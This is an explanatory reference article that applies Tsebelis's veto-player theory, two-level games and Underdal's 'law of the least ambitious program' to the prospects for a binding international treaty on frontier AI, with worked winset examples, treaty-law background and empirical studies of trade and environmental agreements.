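# Veto players and binding international agreements on frontier AI safety

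## What are veto players, and what would a binding agreement on frontier AI be?

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some governments rewrite their laws often and others rarely do. It also applies to negotiations between states, where one refusal can block any change. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and several governments have called for international rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some want a treaty that binds states. As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI. Who would hold a veto partly determines whether one could come about and what would happen to it afterwards.

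### Veto players and the status quo

The term "veto players" comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, who uses it in *Veto Players* (2002) for the individual or collective actors that must agree before a policy can change. The status quo is the rule that stays in force if they agree on nothing new. Having no rule also counts as a status quo. If a city has no law on electric scooters, for example, people may ride them anywhere, and they can continue to do so if the council cannot agree on a law.

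The United States is the standard example. A federal bill normally becomes law when the House, the Senate and the President all accept it. If the House votes to raise the fuel tax but the Senate rejects the bill, the old rate stays, as it would if the House had refused or the President had vetoed the bill. The President's veto is a little weaker than the other two because two thirds of each chamber can override it, as Tsebelis (2000) notes in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*.

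In that example the constitution creates the vetoes, and Tsebelis calls their holders institutional veto players. Partisan veto players get their power from party politics. Tsebelis imagines a parliament of five parties with a fifth of the seats each. Any three can pass a law, so no single party can block one. But if three of the parties form a lasting coalition government, passing a law requires all three to agree, so each has a veto that is not in the constitution. This is why Tsebelis groups Italy with the United States as countries with many veto players, although Italy has a parliamentary system with many parties and the United States has a presidential system with two.

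Tsebelis argues from a formal model that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. Whether that is good or bad depends on what people think of the status quo. For example, he expects many veto players to preserve high budget deficits in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low deficits in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland.

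### Frontier AI and the case for limiting it

A model at the frontier this year will no longer be there once stronger ones appear, so a law or treaty needs a firmer test of which models it covers. Most proposals use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which training a model is either forbidden or subject to legal duties, such as an outside audit.

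*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and gives the reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage, so compute serves as a first filter. It is also easier to track than most things about AI, because it depends on physical chips from a small number of suppliers. The EU's AI Act classes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) as having "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

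Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds, which range over a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Any threshold would also become outdated, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review the threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing about thresholds in general, think reviews every couple of months may be necessary.

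Proponents want to prevent two broad kinds of harm. People could misuse advanced models, and Scholefield and colleagues mention cyberattacks, fake content, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The models could also go wrong themselves, even to the point where humans lose control of them, which some experts think could lead to human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely or how near this is. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign whose signatories include former heads of state and Nobel laureates, adds mass unemployment, large-scale manipulation and human rights violations. The most drastic proposals focus on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the US and China cap the scale of training and restrict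 dangerous research, while leaving current, safe uses of AI alone.

National laws could do some of this. Advocates of a treaty argue that the harms would cross borders, that the supply chain for AI chips is global, and that a country that restrains its own developers will worry about falling behind one that does not. Because of that worry, a treaty would have to include rivals, which is why vetoes matter.

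### How an agreement becomes binding

A treaty is an agreement between states that creates duties under international law. A state takes on those duties only by consenting to them, usually in two steps. First, a representative signs the text, which shows that the state intends to join and obliges it in the meantime not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally accepting that it is bound, often years later and often after a vote in the national legislature. Some treaties become binding on signature alone, but governments rarely use these for important matters.

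One state's ratification does not bring a treaty into force, the point at which its duties begin to apply. Most treaties set their own condition for this. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of 2024, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, requires five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. Its duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not limit the training of frontier models. Where a treaty sets no condition, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires every state that negotiated the text to consent before it enters into force.

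Amendments also depend on consent. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and the original text still governs their relations with the other parties. Many treaties can work this way, but a cap on training compute could hardly do so, because a country's rivals could still train up to the old cap after it had accepted a lower one.

States can also leave, but only under certain conditions. Under the Vienna Convention, as Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a party may withdraw on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a party may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. There is also a narrow exception for an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely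 such change in AI would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the states inside it.

Many treaties avoid these arguments with a withdrawal clause and a notice period. For a compute cap, Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond before an outsider caught up. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau earlier compared 86 international agreements, most of which have longer notice periods.

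A state that breaks a binding treaty acts unlawfully, and other states may respond, but usually nobody can force it to comply. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaching an AI agreement, and that their main reason to comply would be to avoid damage to their reputations. That may be too pessimistic if members could shut down one another's chips remotely, as some researchers propose, but no such system exists at the scale a treaty would need.

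Declarations and voluntary commitments create no legal duty. International lawyers call many of them soft law, a category that covers resolutions, recommendations, codes of conduct and standards. A government can join a declaration without asking its parliament and drop it without breaking any law, and a company can likewise drop a voluntary promise to a government. Most existing arrangements on frontier AI are non-binding. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a framework under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. In October the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono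 (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a voluntary step towards self-regulation.

Understandings between governments can be just as informal. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent presented this as a major achievement of the trip, and it may prove to be one. But it is a reported agreement between two leaders, with no ratification to follow, and it covers the military use of AI, not how powerful a model anyone may build.

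In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Days later Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, a treaty that would set general duties first and leave the detail to later agreements (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A year earlier, the Red Lines campaigners had asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, which is now weeks away (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). Some researchers doubt that treaties are feasible any time soon and would rather build on voluntary instruments, hoping that these lead to binding ones.

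### Consensus, unanimity and majority

Who holds a veto depends on how a group makes decisions. Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if every participant supports it. Under consensus, the chair puts forward a text, which passes without a vote if nobody formally objects. A delegation that dislikes the text can stay quiet and let it through, which is often easier to defend at home than voting yes. Any participant can block a proposal under either rule, so every participant is a veto player. This also applies to voluntary texts adopted by consensus, such as the UN General Assembly's December 2025 review of digital policy, which creates no treaty duties.

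Under majority voting, no single participant has a veto, but a large enough minority can block a decision together. A simple majority is more than half. A qualified majority is a higher threshold short of unanimity, such as two thirds.

Tsebelis illustrates the difference with the European Union. For years its member governments made laws by unanimity in practice, even where the rules allowed a majority vote, because of an informal bargain known as the Luxembourg compromise. Any one of them could therefore hold up a law. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, brought in qualified majority voting, and within five years the governments had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The voting rule probably doesn't explain all of this progress, since the governments had committed themselves to the single market in the same act.

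Majority voting applies only partly to treaties. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, two thirds of the states voting at an international conference can adopt a text. Adoption only settles the wording, and a state that voted against the text can decline to ratify the treaty and so not be bound by it. One state therefore usually cannot stop the others from making a treaty, and they cannot make it join. Its refusal works as a veto only if the treaty cannot enter into force or achieve its purpose without that state. Such a state is a required signatory. The United States and China are the obvious candidates for frontier AI. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%.

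A veto protects the status quo, which would change if governments ever concluded a treaty. There are currently no international limits on frontier AI, and a required signatory can keep it that way by refusing to sign. The question for now is whether governments can make an agreement at all.

Suppose they do, and forbid training above 10²⁵ FLOP without an audit. That threshold is now the status quo. As algorithms improve, models just under it become as dangerous as earlier models above it, and the parties may not be able to lower it in time. The rule could also prove too strict. Research might show that a restricted kind of model is safe, and most parties might want to lift the restriction, but one government whose industry benefits from it might refuse. Could a binding agreement then lock in a rule that most of its members consider outdated?

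## Why do more vetoes, and more distant ones, make change harder?

The claim that change gets harder as veto players become more numerous and their preferences grow further apart comes from a geometric model. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) places every actor at its ideal point, the policy it would choose if it decided alone, and assumes that it prefers whichever of two policies is closer to that point. A government that wants a moderate limit on AI training would therefore accept a somewhat looser or stricter one, as long as that limit is closer to its ideal point than the status quo is.

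### Which policies can replace the status quo

On a hypothetical scale of strictness for AI rules, 0 means no rules and 10 means a ban on training new models. The status quo is 1. Three parties must all agree to any change, and their ideal points are 3, 4 and 7.

The party at 3 is two steps from the status quo, so it prefers any policy less than two steps from 3, between 1 and 5. The party at 4 accepts anything between 1 and 7, and the party at 7 accepts anything stricter than 1. The winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo, therefore runs from 1 to 5. When every veto player wants stricter rules, the one closest to the status quo sets the upper end of the winset. If its ideal point is *m* and the status quo is *q*, the winset runs from *q* to 2*m* − *q*, so the upper end here is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

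Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure policy stability, the difficulty of making a significant change. A large winset leaves some options open even if several prove impractical. A small one allows only minor changes, which the parties may not pursue because negotiating takes time and effort.

If the status quo were 5, the party at 3 would refuse anything stricter and the party at 7 would refuse anything looser. The same deadlock arises at any status quo from 3 to 7. These policies make up the Pareto set, the policies that nobody can change without making at least one veto player worse off. A status quo inside the Pareto set has an empty winset. In the example, the status quo is outside the set, at 1, so all three parties can gain from a change. They would all welcome a move from 1 to 2 but would like 3 even better, so a sensible deal lies between 3 and 5.

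### Why counting veto players can mislead

Suppose a fourth party must also agree. If its ideal point is 5, it accepts anything between 1 and 9, and the winset still runs from 1 to 5. If its ideal point is 2, it accepts nothing stricter than 3, so the winset shrinks to between 1 and 3. If its ideal point is 0.5, it thinks the existing rules are too strict. It would accept only something looser than 1, which the other three would reject, so the winset is empty.

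An extra veto player can therefore shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it, because a new policy must still satisfy everyone who already had a veto. Tsebelis calls a player "absorbed" if its ideal point lies within the Pareto set of the others, as 5 does here. Adding an absorbed player never changes the winset, wherever the status quo is. His proof works for any number of issues. If all the other players prefer a new policy to the status quo, their ideal points all lie on the new policy's side of a boundary halfway between the two. Every point between them is on that side too, including the absorbed player's ideal point, so that player also prefers the new policy.

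French politics in the 1980s provides an example. The government could make some changes by ordinance, a decree that needs the President's signature. When François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority in parliament, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A President from the majority's own camp has the same formal power, but it makes no practical difference.

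Because of absorption, counting formal vetoes can badly overstate how hard change is. Ten governments with similar views may block less than two with opposite ones. But an absorbed party can still matter later. A party at 9 would not affect the winset today, because it also wants stricter rules than 1. If the parties later adopted a rule at 8 and most came to regret it, the party at 9 would stop them from loosening it.

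Distance matters for a similar reason. The further apart the veto players are, the more of the scale their Pareto set covers, and the more likely the status quo is to fall inside it. With parties spread from 3 to 7, no status quo within that 40% of the scale could be changed. With parties spread from 1 to 9, the share would be 80%. Moving one party further away does not always make change harder, though. If the party at 7 in the first example moved to 10 while the status quo stayed at 1, the winset would still run from 1 to 5.

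When a treaty covers more than one issue, distance between governments can make change harder even if they all want change. Suppose a treaty already has a cap on training compute and a system of inspections. One government wants only a tighter cap, another wants only more inspections, and both are equally dissatisfied. If policies are plotted with one issue on each axis, each government accepts those inside a circle around its ideal point. The overlap between the two circles covers only about 18% of each. It would be complete if the governments wanted the same change and zero if they wanted opposite changes.

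Ganghof (2003) points out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that these results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that every actor gives each issue equal weight and that nobody can pay anybody else to agree. Without those assumptions, he notes, even many veto players could easily agree if they cared about different issues. The government that wants the cap might accept costly inspections because it barely minds them, and the other might accept the cap for the same reason. Ganghof also warns that researchers can infer what actors want only from how they behave, which is what they are trying to explain. An analyst who chooses the players and their preferences afterwards can nearly always find a veto to blame. Analysts of AI talks face the same temptation, because governments rarely publish what they would accept.

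### Why a majority vote blocks less

A legislature or a council of governments can also be a veto player if a new policy needs its approval. If it decides by majority, Tsebelis treats it as one collective veto player, because no member can block a proposal alone. Change would be much harder if each member held a veto.

In an example with five parties, the ideal points are 0.5, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the status quo is still 1. The voting rule determines which of the votes a proposal needs is hardest to win.

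| Votes needed for change | Ideal point of the deciding party | Policies that can replace the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (simple majority) | 3 | between 1 and 5 |
| 4 of 5 (qualified majority) | 2 | between 1 and 3 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.5 | none |

The Single European Act made this kind of switch. In Tsebelis's terms, it turned twelve individual veto players, one for each government, into a single collective player, the Council of Ministers. For example, according to Hovi and Sprinz (2006) in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, talks on requiring catalytic converters stalled over small cars in the late 1980s because too many governments were reluctant. After the voting rule changed, the Council agreed on an ambitious standard, although they add that other factors helped.

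However, the governments could only give up their vetoes unanimously. CVCE's *The signing of the Single European Act* records that nine of them signed the act on 17 February 1986 and the other three on 28 February, and that it came into force on 1 July 1987, after all twelve had ratified it. In Denmark, 56.2% of voters approved it in a referendum. If they had rejected it, the old rule would probably have lasted longer.

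Nominal majority rule can also work more like unanimity. Tsebelis gives the example of a party that votes against everything. If the party at 7 in the table rejected every compromise, a simple majority would need three of the remaining four votes, and the range would narrow from between 1 and 5 to between 1 and 3, as if the rule required four votes out of five. A campaign for a complete ban could have this effect if it refused any weaker limit. Absences have a similar effect when a proposal needs a majority of all members, not just those present. If half are absent, everyone who turns up has to vote yes.

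The last of Tsebelis's three factors, after number and distance, is internal cohesion, meaning how closely the members of a collective player agree. Under simple majority rule, disagreement among members makes change somewhat easier, because a proposal that fails with one majority may win with another. He measures this disagreement with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with a majority of members on or to each side of it. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre lies at distance *d* from the status quo, any policy that can win a majority lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. An individual's yolk has radius zero, so an individual accepts only policies within *d* of their own position. Tsebelis argues that President Clinton's ambitious health reform failed in the 1990s because the status quo lay between the positions of the President, the House and the Senate, but that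 small changes passed later because disagreement within the two chambers left some room for change.

Under a qualified majority, the effect of cohesion reverses, because a proposal needs the support of some of the more reluctant members and is easier to pass if they stand close to the rest. If all five parties stood between 2.8 and 3.2, even a unanimity rule would allow any policy between 1 and 4.6.

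The design of an AI agreement would determine which of these situations its members face. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body would maintain the limits on AI research and deployment, but each member of the Executive Council could veto the technical body's decisions. Each Council member would therefore be an individual veto player and could keep a limit in place even if all the others wanted to change it.

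### What control of the proposal adds

The winset contains the policies that could pass, and whoever writes the proposal can often choose among them. Tsebelis calls an actor who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer an agenda setter. With the original three parties, if the party at 7 wrote the proposal, it would propose something just short of 5, the strictest rule that the party at 3 would still accept. If the party at 3 wrote it instead, it would propose 3 and the others would accept.

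That difference shrinks as the winset shrinks. Once the party at 2 joins, nothing above 3 can pass, and the choice of agenda setter can only move the result between 2 and 3. Once the party at 0.5 joins, it makes no difference who writes the text, because no text can pass. At a treaty conference, a chair who presents a final draft in the last hours has some of the agenda setter's power, but only if there is a text that all the delegations would accept.

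The order of votes can matter even without a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Hovi and Sprinz describe two parties who both want change but prefer different proposals. Suppose the status quo is 1, the parties' ideal points are 3 and 4, and each has proposed its own ideal point. If they vote on 4 first, the party at 3 can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept 3 rather than be left with 1. If they vote on 3 first, the party at 4 can do the same and get 4. The proposal voted on first loses, so the stricter rule can win even though both parties have a veto.

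### Governments that also need consent at home

The analysis so far treats each government as a single actor, but in practice its negotiators need support at home. Putnam (1988) describes them as playing at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with legislators, agencies and interest groups. He uses "ratification" for any domestic process needed to approve a deal or carry it out, whether or not it involves a vote. For example, ratification fails if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated. Dictatorships can also have domestic veto players, such as the army or the ruling party.

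A deal is possible only if some agreement could win approval in both countries. Putnam distinguishes breaking a promise on purpose from being unable to keep it, which he calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports for customs, but Congress never ratified this commitment. A government may hesitate to sign an AI agreement even with a trustworthy counterpart if it doubts that the counterpart's legislature will approve it.

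Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, combined this idea with Tsebelis's theory in a model of trade agreements and tested it on historical data. In the model, two governments negotiate a text that a domestic veto player, such as a legislature, can accept or reject but not amend. The governments choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, a standard rule known as the Nash bargaining solution.

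The strictness scale can replace their scale of trade barriers. Suppose the two governments' ideal points are 3 and 7 and the status quo is 1. At any policy *x* between 3 and 5, the government at 7 gains *x* − 1 and the government at 3 gains 5 − *x*. The product of these gains is 4 when *x* is 3 and 3 when *x* is 4, and it keeps falling as *x* rises. The governments therefore agree on 3, the less ambitious government's ideal point.

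Now suppose this government needs its legislature's consent. If the legislature's ideal point is 6, nothing changes, because the government is already more reluctant than the legislature. If the ideal point is 1.5, the legislature rejects anything above 2, and the governments have to settle for 2. If the ideal point is 0.5, no deal is possible, although both governments want one. They might try to win the legislature's consent with concessions on other matters, but they would offer no more than the agreement was worth to them, and each additional opponent would increase the concessions needed.

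In this model everyone knows what everyone else wants, so a legislature never rejects a treaty. Governments foresee the rejection and either weaken the text or do not negotiate. The rarity of rejected treaties is therefore poor evidence that domestic vetoes are harmless. Where governments are less well informed, opponents may threaten a veto publicly. In 2006 a Costa Rican presidential candidate, Ottón Solís, promised to block a trade agreement between Costa Rica, its neighbours and the United States. His party was expected to win 18 of the 57 seats in the legislature, enough to prevent the qualified majority needed for ratification.

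### The odds if positions were random

Adding a veto player to a fixed group can never make a deal easier, but real countries differ in their preferences as well as in their number of veto players. Mansfield and colleagues therefore simulated 500 countries, giving each between one and six veto players and drawing every ideal point at random between 0 and 1. They paired every country with every other, making more than 124,000 pairs, and drew a random status quo for each pair. A pair reached a deal unless the status quo lay between the two players farthest apart. Pairs with more veto players reached agreement less often.

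Their rule leads to a formula, which is this reference's own arithmetic and not a result from their article. With *n* veto players, there are *n* ideal points and one status quo, all drawn from the same range. The status quo therefore has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being the lowest of these numbers and the same chance of being the highest. A deal is possible only in those two cases, which have a combined probability of 2/(*n* + 1).

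That gives 67% for two veto players, 50% for three, 29% for six and 7% for 27, the number of states in the EU. For the 193 members of the United Nations it would be 1%. In the simulation a pair could have from 2 to 12 veto players, so the probability ranged from 67% to 15%.

Under the formula, the first few vetoes also reduce the chance of change the most. A third veto player lowers it by 17 percentage points, but a twenty-seventh lowers it by only about a quarter of a point, because the existing players cover most of the range by then and the new one will probably be absorbed. In a bloc of like-minded countries, additional vetoes would similarly make little difference. The 27 EU governments hold more similar views than 27 random draws would, so 7% is too low for them, and the Council does not need unanimity for most laws anyway.

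### When the status quo is almost no rules

For frontier AI, the least realistic part of this calculation is the random status quo. There are no binding international limits, so the status quo lies near the bottom of the scale, and a government that wants even slight limits is on the same side of it as governments that want strict ones. Tsebelis notes that significant change is possible, even with many veto players, when all of them are far from the status quo in the same direction. If that were true of AI, a deal would be possible whether there were 2 governments or 193.

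The number of governments would still affect how much the deal could achieve. If the status quo is 0 and the governments' ideal points are drawn at random between 0 and 10, the lowest averages 10/(*n* + 1), which is 3.3 for two governments, 2.5 for three, 1.4 for six and less than 0.4 for 27. The least willing government would accept at most twice its own ideal point, so even a skilled agenda setter could get 27 governments to agree to only about 0.7 on average. When the status quo is almost no rules, extra vetoes are therefore more likely to weaken an agreement than to prevent it.

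The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described this pattern in a 1980 study of fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious program" holds that where all significant parties must agree, collective action cannot go beyond what the least enthusiastic of them will accept. Hovi and Sprinz explain that the law assumes that decisions need unanimity or consensus, that states consider only the consequences for themselves, and that they judge the proposal on its own merits, without bargains on other issues. The first assumption fits environmental agreements well. In a database of environmental regimes, states used unanimity or consensus in 79% of cases, although the formal rules called for it in only 47%.

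The law allows more ambitious agreements than it may seem to. It only sets a ceiling, which is 5 in the example with three parties, even though the least enthusiastic party would prefer 3. Governments can also get a reluctant party to accept more. In the 1980s the members of the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants under unanimity, and the United Kingdom was the least willing. The others compensated its allies until it was isolated, and it made concessions. In a later version of the law, Underdal gave an effective veto only to pivotal states, meaning those whose signatures are required. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force without the United States, so even a superpower may not be pivotal to every agreement. It would be much harder to argue that the United States is not pivotal to an agreement on frontier AI.

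Underdal's law describes negotiations where no common rule exists yet. Once a rule exists, the advantage can shift to whoever likes it best, and requiring unanimity may then make a strict rule as hard to loosen as it was to adopt.

International AI commitments so far are as shallow as the law would lead us to expect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, as committing them to meet again, and notes that companies' reports under the G7's Hiroshima Process are voluntary. But the paper blames the idea of an AI race for making governments reluctant to restrain their own companies. In Tsebelis's terms, rivalry would pull every ideal point towards 0. A weak declaration could result from such rivalry or from one reluctant government holding back several ambitious ones, and the text would look much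 the same either way.

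## Have vetoes stopped other international agreements?

Researchers have compared hundreds of treaties, most of them on trade or the environment, to see whether vetoes prevent agreements. Several studies find that countries with more domestic veto players make fewer agreements that demand much of them, and that the agreements they do make are weaker. One large study finds no such link. Vetoes held by whole states are easier to observe, because some treaties specify which states must join before they take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 such states and is still not in force thirty years after its adoption.

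### Trade agreements

Mansfield and colleagues tested their model of trade talks on 194 countries from 1950 to 1999. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether the two entered a trade agreement in which both sides lowered barriers. A new agreement appeared in about 0.7% of the 339,910 observations.

The study measured veto players with an index by Witold Henisz, who studies how political institutions affect investment. A country scores 0 if no other branch of government can check its leader. The score rises with each branch that can, and rises further if a different party controls that branch. The United States, for example, scores higher when the President's party does not control Congress. The average country scored about 0.18 and the most constrained about 0.7.

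They then estimated how the score affected the chance of an agreement, controlling for factors such as democracy, economic size, distance and military alliances. Moving one country from the average score to the highest cut the predicted chance by more than 50%. Moving both countries cut it by more than 75%, which meant about 14 fewer pairs of countries entering an agreement each year.

Those figures reflect an extreme comparison, between a typical country and the most constrained one. They also come largely from comparing different countries, and some countries may have many veto players and sign few trade deals for a third reason, such as a long-standing national attitude to trade. Mansfield and colleagues checked for this by adding "fixed effects", which in practice compare each country with itself at other times. The effect remained statistically significant. They describe the new estimates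 as only marginally smaller, but the coefficients they report are less than half the size. The new estimates imply a cut of about 28% for one country and 51% for both, compared with about 55% and 82% originally. Some statisticians distrust fixed effects when the event is this rare, so the smaller figures are not necessarily better. The true effect probably lies somewhere between the two sets of estimates.

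In the main estimates, the odds of reaching an agreement were also about three and a half times as high for military allies as for other pairs of countries. An alliance would therefore more than offset the effect of one highly constrained partner, but not of two.

Vetoes had a larger effect on agreements that required more of their members. Customs unions, common markets and economic unions bind their members to a common external tariff or deeper integration, and for these the coefficients imply cuts of about 62% and 89%. The estimated effect fell by more than half when the researchers included one-sided arrangements, in which the European Community opened its market to poorer countries without asking for the same in return. The theory predicts this, because veto players have nothing to block when a country does not have to change its own rules.

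Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2008), in *Democracy, Veto Players and the Depth of Regional Integration*, argue that deeper integration hurts more firms and workers, and that each additional veto player makes it more likely that at least one of them represents a losing group. Using data on all pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, they found that democracies enter more trade arrangements than other states. Among democracies, those with more veto players enter fewer, and the difference is larger for deeper arrangements.

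Studies that only count agreements also understate the effect of vetoes, because they miss what governments gave up to win approval. Elsig and Allee (2017), in *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, compared postwar trade agreements on more than a dozen features. Agreements made under stronger domestic vetoes had fewer commitments to open markets, weaker procedures for settling disputes, and more opt-outs that allow a government to bring back duties. Underdal's law predicts this kind of dilution when a reluctant state must consent, and the same seems to happen when a reluctant legislature must consent.

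### Environmental treaties

Most trade agreements involve a few countries, which share the gains among themselves. But environmental treaties are often open to all countries, and a country that stays out may still benefit from cleaner air. In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, Spilker and Koubi (2016) tracked, year by year, which of 162 countries ratified each of 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000.

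One study examined whether demanding treaties deter countries from ratifying. It classed a treaty as "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrialised countries, is hard. The 1992 UN climate convention, on which it builds, is soft because it has only the dispute procedure. In a given year, a country had almost 24% lower odds of ratifying a hard treaty than a soft one.

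The results on domestic vetoes were more mixed. Countries whose constitutions require the legislature to approve treaties were no less likely to ratify than countries where the government decides alone. Only a supermajority requirement, such as two thirds, made a clear difference, with the coefficient implying about 32% lower odds of ratification. The United States is the best-known example, but it does not explain the result by itself. Absorption may explain the pattern. A government that controls a majority in parliament is unlikely to lose an ordinary vote, because the legislature's position is close to its own. A supermajority usually requires votes from the opposition, whose position is more likely to lie outside the range of the existing veto players.

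A weakness in the data is that Spilker and Koubi had information on constitutional rules only for 2007 and applied it to the whole period. Their main results did not change when they dropped the countries most likely to have rewritten their constitutions, those in transition from communism.

Other features of a treaty had effects at least as large. Treaties on global public goods, such as a stable climate, had about 42% lower odds of ratification than treaties on domestic ones, such as a country's own wildlife. Treaties that promised technical or financial help to developing countries had about 73% higher odds. Countries also followed one another. A country's yearly chance of ratifying was about ten percentage points higher for the treaty with the most ratifications than for the one with the fewest, in a dataset where that chance was normally below 1%. Some of this difference is probably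 not imitation, because a treaty that is easy to accept would attract many countries even if none copied the others.

*The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) reviews research on the ratification of environmental agreements and cites a study that found countries with more veto players were less likely to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. It describes the results on treaty design as patchy. Most researchers find that tighter obligations reduce participation, but one study of 200 agreements found that stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. That matters for AI because most proposals for a binding limit depend on inspections. If inspections deter few countries, negotiations can focus on where to set the limit.

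All these studies treat the positions of veto players as given. Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2016) ask whether a treaty's early signatories can change them. Scholars often dismiss signing because it is easy for a government to do. But in the 2016 study's model, a legislator who is unsure how serious a problem is learns something from seeing well-informed countries sign. Hugh-Jones et al. tested this on 126 environmental agreements and found ratification more likely when the signatories included countries with a high level of general or specialist knowledge. For AI, this suggests that a signature by the United States, China or the United Kingdom could help persuade parliaments elsewhere. It would do less to persuade legislators in those three countries, who already have better sources of information at home.

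### Treaties of every kind

Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann (2021) report the clearest contrary result in *Domestic Institutions and the Ratification of International Agreements*. They used United Nations treaty records to count the new treaties that 99 democracies joined between 1975 and 2010, an average of 5.5 a year. Of four measures of domestic constraints on the government, two of them by Henisz, only one was linked to the number of treaties, and only weakly. The number of actors whose approval the constitution requires for a treaty made no difference.

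They suggest that two motives may cancel out. A government with few checks on it has trouble making believable promises, because it can reverse its policies at any time. It may join treaties to make its promises harder to break, so fewer vetoes would mean more treaties. A government that faces many checks may join treaties to put pressure on its opponents at home, so more vetoes would mean more treaties. For example, some governments have accepted loans from the International Monetary Fund without needing their opponents' consent, and then used the loan conditions to push through reforms that those opponents had resisted.

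This result counts strongly against the broad claim that countries with many veto players avoid treaties in general, but it does not refute the finding on trade. The count gives a minor technical convention the same weight as a treaty that reshapes an economy, and the data do not separate treaties by subject or number of parties. If vetoes mainly block demanding agreements, the total could easily hide their effect. The sample also leaves out dictatorships, which make up most of the countries with no effective checks on the leader. A cap on AI training would be among the most demanding treaties any government had considered, so the trade and environmental results are more relevant to it.

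### Who really holds a veto?

Ganghof's warning that an analyst can nearly always find a veto to blame applies to all these studies. His example is Giuliano Bonoli's study of pension reform, which found that the British government made large concessions even though it faced few formal vetoes. Bonoli then split the British executive into several players, which made the veto explanation fit again. Ganghof thinks the government may have realised that its first plan would be too expensive or lose too many votes.

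He also criticizes researchers for treating different kinds of veto as equivalent, or for weighting them without giving a reason. One well-known index of constitutional obstacles gives a strong second chamber or strong federalism twice the weight of a presidency or a referendum. This weighting raises the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best support its creators' argument. He warns that with many such indices available, at least one will probably correlate with whatever a researcher wants to explain.

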